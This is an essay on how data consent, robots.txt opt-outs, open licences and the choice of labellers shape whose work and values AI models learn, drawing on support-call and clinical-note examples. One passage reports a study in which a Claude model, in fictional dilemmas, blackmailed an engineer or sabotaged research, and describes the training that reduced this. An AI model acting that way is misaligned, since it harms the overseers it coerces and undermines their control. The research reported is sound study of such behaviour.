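When employers control the records, each employer's decision includes or excludes a whole workplace from the training data. Companies that are closing have the most reason to sell. The chief executive of SimpleClosure, which helps companies shut down, says that 47 percent of its deals now include code or data, Newsroom America reports. A company with better prospects can more easily refuse. Eight days after the AI start-up Warmly announced that HubSpot would acquire it, the data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's chats, code, files and meeting transcripts. Warmly's founder turned down this offer and several similar approaches, according to 财联社.

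A developer that relies on records from failed start-ups will have many records of small teams in a hurry and few of established companies doing routine work. The records may still be good, because a start-up with excellent engineers can fail when nobody wants its product.

Letting employers decide also means that more of the recorded work comes from places where workers have little legal protection. Meta, for instance, didn't extend its recording programme to Europe, so the clicks it collected came from American employees. Where the records come from can matter even for simple jobs. A support agent in the European Union often has to tell customers that they can return an online purchase within 14 days. A model trained on American chats would have few examples of this to learn from.

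If developers pay individuals instead, the people who need the money will be the most likely to accept. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users how much they would want for data such as their posts and lists of friends. The answers could lead to real sales, so participants had a reason to be honest. People who asked for less tended to be younger, poorer and less educated. The study didn't cover work records, but an offer of $50 for old chats would presumably also appeal most to support agents who are short of money.

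A developer buying data can reduce this bias without paying much more. Lin and Strulov-Shlain varied the prices people saw first and whether sharing was the default. At any given price, choosing the version of the offer that gave the most representative sample, rather than the most data, reduced the bias by 47 percent on average and the amount of data by only 8 percent. A developer can make this choice only if it knows what a representative sample would look like.

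### Opt-outs and the companies that set them

An opt-out rule is likely to leave in the data people who don't know about the rule or don't mind it. GitHub's rule for Copilot sessions also exempts business plans, so the sessions GitHub can use will come disproportionately from students, hobbyists and freelancers, even if no individual user opts out.

Website owners usually opt out through a file called robots.txt, where they can ask named crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026. Between 0.7 and 3.8 percent opted out, depending on the country. Many of the owners hadn't made that choice themselves. In the Czech Republic, one default setting on the online shop platform Shoptet produced 78 percent of the opt-outs, and without it the national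 rate would fall from 3.8 to 0.8 percent. When platforms switched the opt-out on by default, it covered 60 to 95 percent of their sites, compared with at most 2.1 percent when owners had to switch it on themselves.

A Czech shop's product descriptions may therefore be missing from a model because of its hosting company, even if the shopkeeper would have liked to appear in a chatbot's answers. Popular sites opted out at 3.6 to 13 times the rate of other sites, perhaps because their owners have better advice or more valuable content. Lawenda had no data on what owners wanted, so could not tell how many of the owners who didn't opt out were uninformed and how many were indifferent.

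Journalism provides a real version of the clinicians' example. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked 3,668 news outlets that an independent organisation had rated for accuracy. OpenAI's training crawler was disallowed by 55 percent of the highly rated outlets and 4 percent of the low-rated ones. If there were 100 outlets of each kind, a developer that respected these restrictions could use 45 highly rated outlets and 96 low-rated ones.

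*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025, while the share among misinformation sites stayed below 10 percent.

There are signs that opt-outs affect training data. FineWeb is a cleaned collection of English text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that highly accurate news sources supplied 0.46 percent of FineWeb's text in the 2020 release and 0.26 percent in the 2025 release. Opt-outs may not be the only cause of this decline. FineWeb improved by another measure, as the share that an automated test rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since.

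### What it costs to honour opt-outs

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) found that excluding pages from sites that refused AI crawlers made little difference to a model's average test score, though developers sometimes warn that having to respect every refusal will make models worse. Their study, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, used FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb rated most educational. They removed every page whose site refused AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the text by 8 percent. They then trained one model on the full collection and another on what remained, each with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the refused pages averaged 42.8 percent and the other 42.5, a difference too small to mean much. When they removed another 1,158 news publishers, the average was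 42.6.

The losses were in narrower areas. The model trained without opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, on questions designed to mislead it, and on medicine. When Fan and colleagues restored the opted-out medical sites near the end of a much longer training run, the score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and the score on a set of public health and science questions rose from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. Restoring news sites, or mathematics and science sites, made no consistent difference.

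The filtering does little harm overall, partly because other websites repeat what the excluded ones published. After the filtering, 0.27 percent of documents still shared a 50-word passage with the *New York Times*, down from 0.35 percent. A publisher that opts out may therefore keep less of its work out of a model than it hopes.

Private records of work rarely have copies elsewhere, but many contain the same skills. If half of all support agents refused permission, a developer would still have plenty of examples of agents asking what the error message says. The records of a dozen surgeons who perform a rare operation would be much harder to replace. The medical result fits this pattern, though the models were small, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would lose more.

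These test scores also don't show whose work a model imitates. The filtering reduced the collection's share of news articles and science writing and increased its share of personal blogs. Two models can answer the same factual questions correctly even if one learned to explain the facts from science reporters and the other from bloggers.

### Models trained on openly licensed text

A stricter rule would let developers use only text whose owners have already given everyone permission. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources and trained two models with seven billion parameters each. The one trained on less text, one trillion tokens, beat models from 2023 and 2024 of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests. It was strong in coding and academic knowledge but weaker on HellaSwag, a test of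 common sense about everyday situations. The collection has few of the personal blogs, tutorials and pieces about hobbies and sport in which such situations appear. Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on far more text (36 trillion tokens), did better than both Common Pile models on most tests.

Using only openly licensed records also changes which experts a model imitates. The Common Pile contains patents, court opinions, open-access research, answers from Stack Exchange and logs of public chats about the Ubuntu operating system since 2004. A model that learned technical support from these sources would learn largely from volunteers who help strangers with free software, and far less from paid agents who have to calm angry customers. The Common Pile's code comes from people who chose permissive licences, so it leaves out share-alike projects and the private code that companies write for themselves.

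Kandpal and colleagues weighted their sources to make the finished model more capable. They trained a small model on each large source and gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well, repeating some of the best text up to six times. This weighting doesn't correct for whose work is missing, which would require comparing the people represented in the sources with everyone who does the work.

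Later projects suggest that how much a licence filter hurts model performance depends on what replaces the lost text. *MixtureVitae* (2025) adds text generated by permissively licensed AI models, and models trained on the resulting collection beat those trained on other permissively licensed collections. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compared MixtureVitae with FineWeb-Edu on 11 tests. Their average scores were close, mainly because of two tests that favour models trained on instructions. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu averaged 0.64 and MixtureVitae 0.59. Synthetic text also brings back the problem of whose work is in the data, because the models that generated it were trained on people's writing.

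Two projects from 2026 show what such filters remove:

- The developers of *EngGPT2* (2026) searched their training data for signs of copyright. They flagged 24 percent of the records, and their filter excluded whole categories of editorial and scientific writing.
- *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to judge the evidence in research articles. Using only permissively licensed articles cut the training set from 2,657 to 1,431, but accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points.

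The second result is encouraging for narrow tasks, where different articles may teach much the same skill.

### What nobody recorded and what buyers want

Even if all 1,000 clinicians agree, the model will learn only from what they recorded. A clinician who prescribes an antibiotic records the drug, dose and date. One who spends ten minutes explaining why the patient doesn't need it may write only "reassured". So even a complete archive can teach a model more about prescribing than about deciding not to prescribe. *A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall* describes a study of jaundiced babies in which researchers made a similar mistake by interviewing doctors who had prescribed light treatment but not those who had decided against it.

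People also deliberately keep some of their work off the record. An engineer may walk over to a colleague's desk to admit that she doesn't understand a fault, then post only the solution in the team's chat. If staff learned that the chat was for sale, they would withhold more of what they know, and the chat would leave out even more of their work. Permission can't fix this, because it only lets a developer use work that was recorded.

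Buyers choose among existing archives. According to Newsroom America, Nick Heiner of Surge AI looks for varied and detailed conversations, and thinks one company's chats may be more valuable than all of another's chats, emails and calendars. Buyers also want linked records that follow a problem to its solution. The Android developers who received Google's offer included some whose apps had millions of downloads, SmarterArticles reports.

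These criteria favour companies that write everything down. A remote software team that argues about each decision in a chat channel produces an excellent archive, while a repair shop whose best mechanic teaches by pointing at the engine produces almost nothing, although he may be the better teacher. If developers train mainly on written records like the software team's, their models may default to long written discussion as the normal way to solve a problem. The trade in such data is growing. Protege, which helps companies decide whether they can sell their data, handled at least $100 million in deals in 2026 by August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to 财联社.

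### Selection without permission

Developers can fairly reply that unrestricted use is selective too. They would take whatever is easiest to reach, and their filters can exclude the work of people who never refused permission. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that about half of the million most visited websites are mainly in English. They also cite research showing that the filters developers use to remove undesirable pages disproportionately exclude text by and about minorities.

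Collecting records without permission can also skew the data. Suppose the developer in the clinicians' example needs no permission but can easily copy records from only one brand of software. If 20 percent of the cautious clinicians and 70 percent of the free prescribers use it, the dataset holds records from 120 cautious clinicians and 280 free prescribers. Free prescribers then make up 70 percent of the data, up from 57 percent when the developer asked everyone. Data collected with consent therefore shouldn't be compared to a perfect sample, which no developer has.

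But a permission rule usually doesn't remove the convenience problem. If the developer asks only the clinicians who use that software, and they agree at the original rates, it gets 36 cautious clinicians and 168 free prescribers. The free prescribers' share rises to 82 percent. The two effects can also partly cancel, for example if the people hardest to reach are the most willing to agree.

One advantage of asking permission is that it can produce a list of who was asked. A developer that asks all 1,000 clinicians knows that 580 are missing from its data, and it can ask the health service how those 580 prescribe on average without opening anyone's records. A developer that copies whatever it can reach could request the same figures, but it would first have to find out how many clinicians there are. Lawenda made a similar check for Slovak websites by comparing the sites listed in Common Crawl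 with a random sample from the national registry. The Common Crawl list missed about a third of the opt-outs, largely because sites that block its crawler rarely appear in it.

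## Whose values AI systems take from work records

Even a dataset that included every support agent and every clinician would contain other people's priorities, because workers rarely choose freely how to do their jobs. An agent may end a call after four minutes, even though she thinks the customer needs longer, because her employer has set a five-minute target. A doctor may order a scan he considers pointless because he fears a lawsuit. Another agent may refuse a refund she would happily give because company policy forbids refunds after 30 days. The records of these decisions rarely include the target, the fear of a lawsuit or the refund policy that led to them.

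A model that imitates experts learns what they did in each situation but not why, so it may keep doing the same thing after the reason no longer applies. If a company extends its refund period to 60 days, a support agent changes her answer the same morning, while a model trained on her old chats may go on refusing refunds that are now allowed. Similarly, a model trained on the records of doctors who ordered some scans only to avoid lawsuits could recommend those scans at a hospital in a country where patients seldom sue.

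### One refund request and three labels

Suppose a customer phones the accounting-software company to ask for a refund because the payroll add-on has locked her out three times this month. The archive holds 100 calls like hers. In 50, the agent offered a discount on next year's subscription. In 30, the agent traced the fault, which usually took half an hour, and in the other 20 the agent gave a refund. A developer wants to fine-tune a model on only the good calls, so somebody has to decide which calls were good.

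The employer counts a call as good if it took less than 15 minutes and the customer was still subscribing a month later. The agents care whether the lockouts stopped. The customers care whether they got a fair result, which for most of them means a refund. With invented but plausible numbers, the good calls might look like this:

| Who labels the calls | Discount | Repair | Refund | Model's most probable action |
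|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all 100 calls) | 50 | 30 | 20 | Discount, 50% |
| The employer | 40 | 5 | 5 | Discount, 80% |
| The agents | 5 | 27 | 4 | Repair, 75% |
| The customers | 5 | 9 | 18 | Refund, 56% |

All four models are trained on the same agents' calls, so permission to use the calls doesn't determine what a model does with customers. An agent might agree to the use of her calls because she hopes more customers will get their software repaired. She could then find that the model persuades people to keep paying for a faulty add-on.

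Leaving the calls unlabelled wouldn't remove the employer's influence either. The agents may have offered so many discounts because the company measured how many customers they kept. The employer's label is also the easiest to collect, since the company already stores the length of each call and the status of each subscription, but would have to ask the agents and customers for their labels.

### Doubt and blame in clinical notes

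A doctor can record that a patient "still has 10/10 pain" or that he "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". The two notes report the same symptom, but the second casts doubt on it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested whether AI models respond to this difference. They wrote fictional notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then inserted up to 21 expressions of doubt, blame or contempt without changing the vital signs or laboratory results. Nine leading models chose among four treatment plans for each patient. The researchers scored the plans from 0 (most dismissive) to 100 (most comprehensive).

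All nine models tended to choose less care after reading the stigmatising notes, and a single sentence was enough to change their choices significantly. The wording mattered far more than the patient's name, age, gender or race. More step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Asking the model to start by rewriting the note in neutral language helped less.

The scoring treats more care as better, which is debatable when the most comprehensive plan is a high dose of an opioid. But wording that adds no medical facts shouldn't change the dose in either direction. A bigger limitation is that Huang and colleagues put the notes in the prompt rather than training a model on them. Their results are good evidence that a tool can pass one doctor's doubts about a patient on to the next, but they don't establish that training on such notes would make a model doubt other patients.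 Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same cases, one with neutral wording and one with wording that expresses doubt, and giving both copies neutral notes about new patients.

A model trained on clinical notes would encounter a lot of stigmatising language. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found it in 42.8 to 59.1 percent of several major types of clinical note. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* adds that staff can copy these terms from one note to the next, so a model might learn from a single doctor's remark ten times.

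Ambient scribes could reduce stigmatising language in clinical notes, since a clinician who resents a difficult patient would no longer write the first draft. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes at a Californian health system with the versions that clinicians signed. At least one of 251 stigmatising terms appeared in 21.4 percent of the drafts and 24.0 percent of the signed versions. Clinicians added such terms to 5,453 sections and removed them from 3,307.

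These percentages probably overstate the problem. The most common match was "control", which can refer to control of a patient's blood pressure, and the word clinicians added most often was "states", as in "the patient states". But clinicians also added "apparently" 853 times, and sometimes called a patient "unreliable" or a "poor historian", meaning someone who describes their medical history badly. A scribe vendor that treated every edit as an expert's correction would train its software to write "apparently" more often.

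Language models may also help remove stigmatizing language from clinical notes. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* proposes using the models to reduce stigma in addiction care and to teach staff about the effects of their wording. Rewriting produced weak results in Huang and colleagues' test, which suggests that a hospital should check such a tool before relying on it.

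### The priorities of clinical models

Doctors also disagree about what matters most when every option is medically reasonable. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built 50 dilemmas to measure this. In one, a psychiatrist must decide whether to hold a patient in hospital against the patient's will. Each dilemma has two options, and the researchers marked whether each option promotes (+1), violates (−1) or doesn't affect (0) four values: autonomy, or respect for the patient's wishes; beneficence, or doing the patient good; nonmaleficence, or avoiding harm; and justice. They then fitted the equation

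$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \sum_{v} w_v\,\Delta_{i,v}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that chose the first option in dilemma $i$, and $\Delta_{i,v}$ is the first option's mark for value $v$ minus the second's. A high weight $w_v$ for autonomy means that someone tends to choose whichever option respects the patient's wishes, even when it does worse on the other values.

Twenty-five American doctors answered each dilemma once, and 12 models answered each one ten times. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70 percent of the doctors chose the same option. For 11 of the 12 models, the typical dilemma produced the same answer all ten times. Eight models had priorities within the range of the individual doctors. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6.1 and 12.8 percent of the total weight, compared with 43.7 percent for the doctors as a group.

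The weights are rough. When other doctors marked the options again, only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of the four values, although the models furthest from the doctors mostly stayed furthest. The models' consistency doesn't depend on the marks, and it may matter more to patients. The models differed from one another about as much as the doctors did, but a patient who dislikes her doctor's priorities can ask for a second opinion from a doctor with different ones, while she usually gets only the model her hospital has bought.

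A model trained on records from one place can reproduce that place's priorities elsewhere. Chandak and colleagues cite research finding that doctors' beliefs about the right treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives did. A model trained on records from a region where doctors treat aggressively might therefore recommend aggressive treatment everywhere.

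Much of this work builds on *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), which argues that values enter a medical model through its data, design and use. Its example is a 14-year-old boy who is short for his age without any known cause. His doctor might think two years of daily growth hormone injections are too much for little or no gain in height. The boy might want them even for an extra two centimetres, and the insurer might not want to pay. Yu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider the case as the doctor, the insurer and the parents in turn, to show how easily a user can steer it. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a similar demonstration, in which the AI's judgement of the same patient and facts changed with the point of view.

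A prompt can also change a model's priorities without telling it whose interests to favour. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that models were more likely to favour autonomy and the patient's benefit when the prompt named an individual or a medical team as the decision-maker than when it named a committee. So a model's poor judgement in a hospital may not come from the records it learned from.

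### How demonstrators and raters change a model

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls. Such a comparison can show whose views a model resembles, but not which part of its training caused the resemblance. Researchers have since changed the training data and measured the effect.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how training on demonstrations changes a model's stance on contested topics. They fine-tuned small open models on one of two popular collections of example answers. During training they repeatedly asked the models 550 questions about 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, is mostly neutral on such topics, while Alpaca, which a language model generated,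 is mostly supportive. After training on WildChat, one model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca instead, the same model's probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, but its probability of a supportive one rose by 0.15.

Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions about immigration. Similarly, a company that fine-tunes a model on support chats wants it to learn how to trace faults, but the model may also learn how readily the company gives refunds. The comparison is imperfect, because political questions differ from refunds, and AI systems rather than workers wrote the answers in both collections.

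The people who rate a model's answers also influence its values. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of responses to prompts about gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings made the models' answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was similar.

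These differences are modest, and people within each group also disagreed a lot. GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models, so "more emotionally aware" means that it gave them higher scores for emotional awareness. Other people's ratings may have shaped how GPT-4o-mini scores.

How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, while following the majority reduced it by 16. Using only unanimous ratings reduced it by 4, probably in part because this discarded most of the data. If three senior agents would repair the add-on and two would refund the customer, a developer that follows the majority trains the model as though nobody had suggested a refund.

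A small group can have a wide influence. Yu and colleagues point out that only about 40 contractors helped train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

### Whether later training overrides imitation

AI developers can reply that work records matter a lot for a model's skills but much less for its values, because after the model has learned from examples, they train it to follow written principles and reward it for good results. On this view, old chats teach a support tool how to find the cause of a lockout, but the developer decides how the tool treats customers.

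Anthropic has published some of the best evidence for this reply. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer or sabotage research. It misbehaved in 22 percent of them. Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15 percent, but training on examples that also included good reasons for the conduct reduced it to about 3 percent. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, a text that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

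Written principles therefore changed the model's behaviour a great deal, while examples of conduct without good reasons changed it much less. Most work records are examples without reasons, so they may be a poor way to teach values of any kind. The consistency that Chandak and colleagues found offers some indirect support for this, because a model that only imitated doctors would have split its ten answers roughly as doctors split.

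But almost everyone condemns blackmail, and few written principles cover the choice between a discount and a refund. Chandak and colleagues note that, under its constitution, Claude should weigh people's autonomy, wellbeing, protection from harm and equal treatment. Doctors accept much the same list and still disagree about the psychiatric patient, because the list doesn't rank these values. Where written principles don't rank values, a model may learn a ranking from examples.

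Other experiments suggest that values learned by imitation can be hard to change. After fine-tuning their models, Bhatia and colleagues trained them further on standard collections of preferred and rejected answers. The models' positions mostly changed little, although one method raised support on questions about climate change by 0.27. The preferred and rejected answers in these collections differ mainly in style, so a model can learn little about values from them. The researchers then made 9,453 pairs of answers, with the two answers in each pair taking opposite sides. When the supportive answers were preferred, one method shifted support on immigration by 0.53. Another method, which penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, didn't shift it at all.

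Later training can therefore override values a model learned by imitation, but the developer has to notice those values and choose a method that can change them. A developer that doesn't know its support chats favour discounts won't write examples to correct this.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that most safety-related behaviour in two Gemini models came from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and from fine-tuning on examples. They fine-tuned versions that had only been pretrained, skipped the later stages, and got results remarkably similar to the released models'. They warn that this may not hold for other companies' models. Google chose the fine-tuning examples, so a developer could still override the values in its data with better examples. But Google DeepMind reports in a follow-up post that filtering out examples with an undesirable trait often works surprisingly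 poorly. For example, a hospital that deleted every note containing the word "insists" might still end up with a model that doubts patients.

The developers also assume in their reply that a model learns from work records before it learns the principles. A company that fine-tunes a finished model on its own archive reverses this order, so its records could weaken the developer's principles. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test this, because they started with models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions.

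Training an AI system by rewarding results avoids imitation, but someone has to choose which results to reward. For the refund request, the employer, the agent and the customer would each reward a different outcome.

### Who decides what counts as good practice

Professional bodies know the work and can revise their standards in public, but they can endorse a flawed standard for years before correcting it. Yu and colleagues describe how guidelines for estimating kidney function recommended a different calculation for Black patients until 2021. Hospitals objected that this could delay these patients' access to transplants, and a national task force recommended a new equation without race. Professional guidance can also overlook practical obstacles. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI’s Defining Issue* gives the example of a recommended therapy that patients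 can't get. Support agents usually have no professional body to set standards for their work.

Employers pay for the tools and are often responsible for the tools' mistakes, and a company is entitled to set its own refund policy. But a hospital that earns money from scans has a reason to label more of them as good practice, and an insurer has a reason to label fewer. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) separates values about resources and business models from values about a patient's care, such as how much risk she accepts. An employer has a much better claim to decide the values about resources and business models than those about a patient's care.

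The people whom experts serve live with the results. A patient, for example, knows best how much an extra two centimetres of height would mean to him. But patients can be wrong about medical facts. A patient with a sore throat may want antibiotics that won't help her and that make other people's infections harder to treat. Patients also differ, so a model trained on the average patient's preferences could suit few of them. A tool can ask each patient what she wants, but a hospital would have to check that her answer changes the recommendation.

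Developers already make many of these decisions when they choose labels and raters. They can correct a mistake for every customer at once, but they often know the least about the job. They usually sell to the employer rather than to the patient or caller, so they have a reason to prefer the employer's labels.

None of the four needs to decide everything. A medical body could forbid tools from offering less pain relief because the word "insists" appears in a patient's notes. Patients could then choose among treatments that meet such standards, and employers could disclose which costs they have asked the tool to consider. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a paper, led by the medical researcher Isaac Kohane, that proposes labels showing the priorities built into clinical AI. These labels would help hospitals choose between tools, but would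 help patients less if they can't choose their hospital.

For work without a professional body, a developer could ask experienced workers and customers to judge a sample. If five agents and five customers each spent three minutes on a summary of each of the 100 refund calls, the task would take 50 hours. The developer could keep all their judgements instead of following the majority. When the two groups disagreed, the tool could show the agent both the repair and the refund and let her discuss them with the customer.
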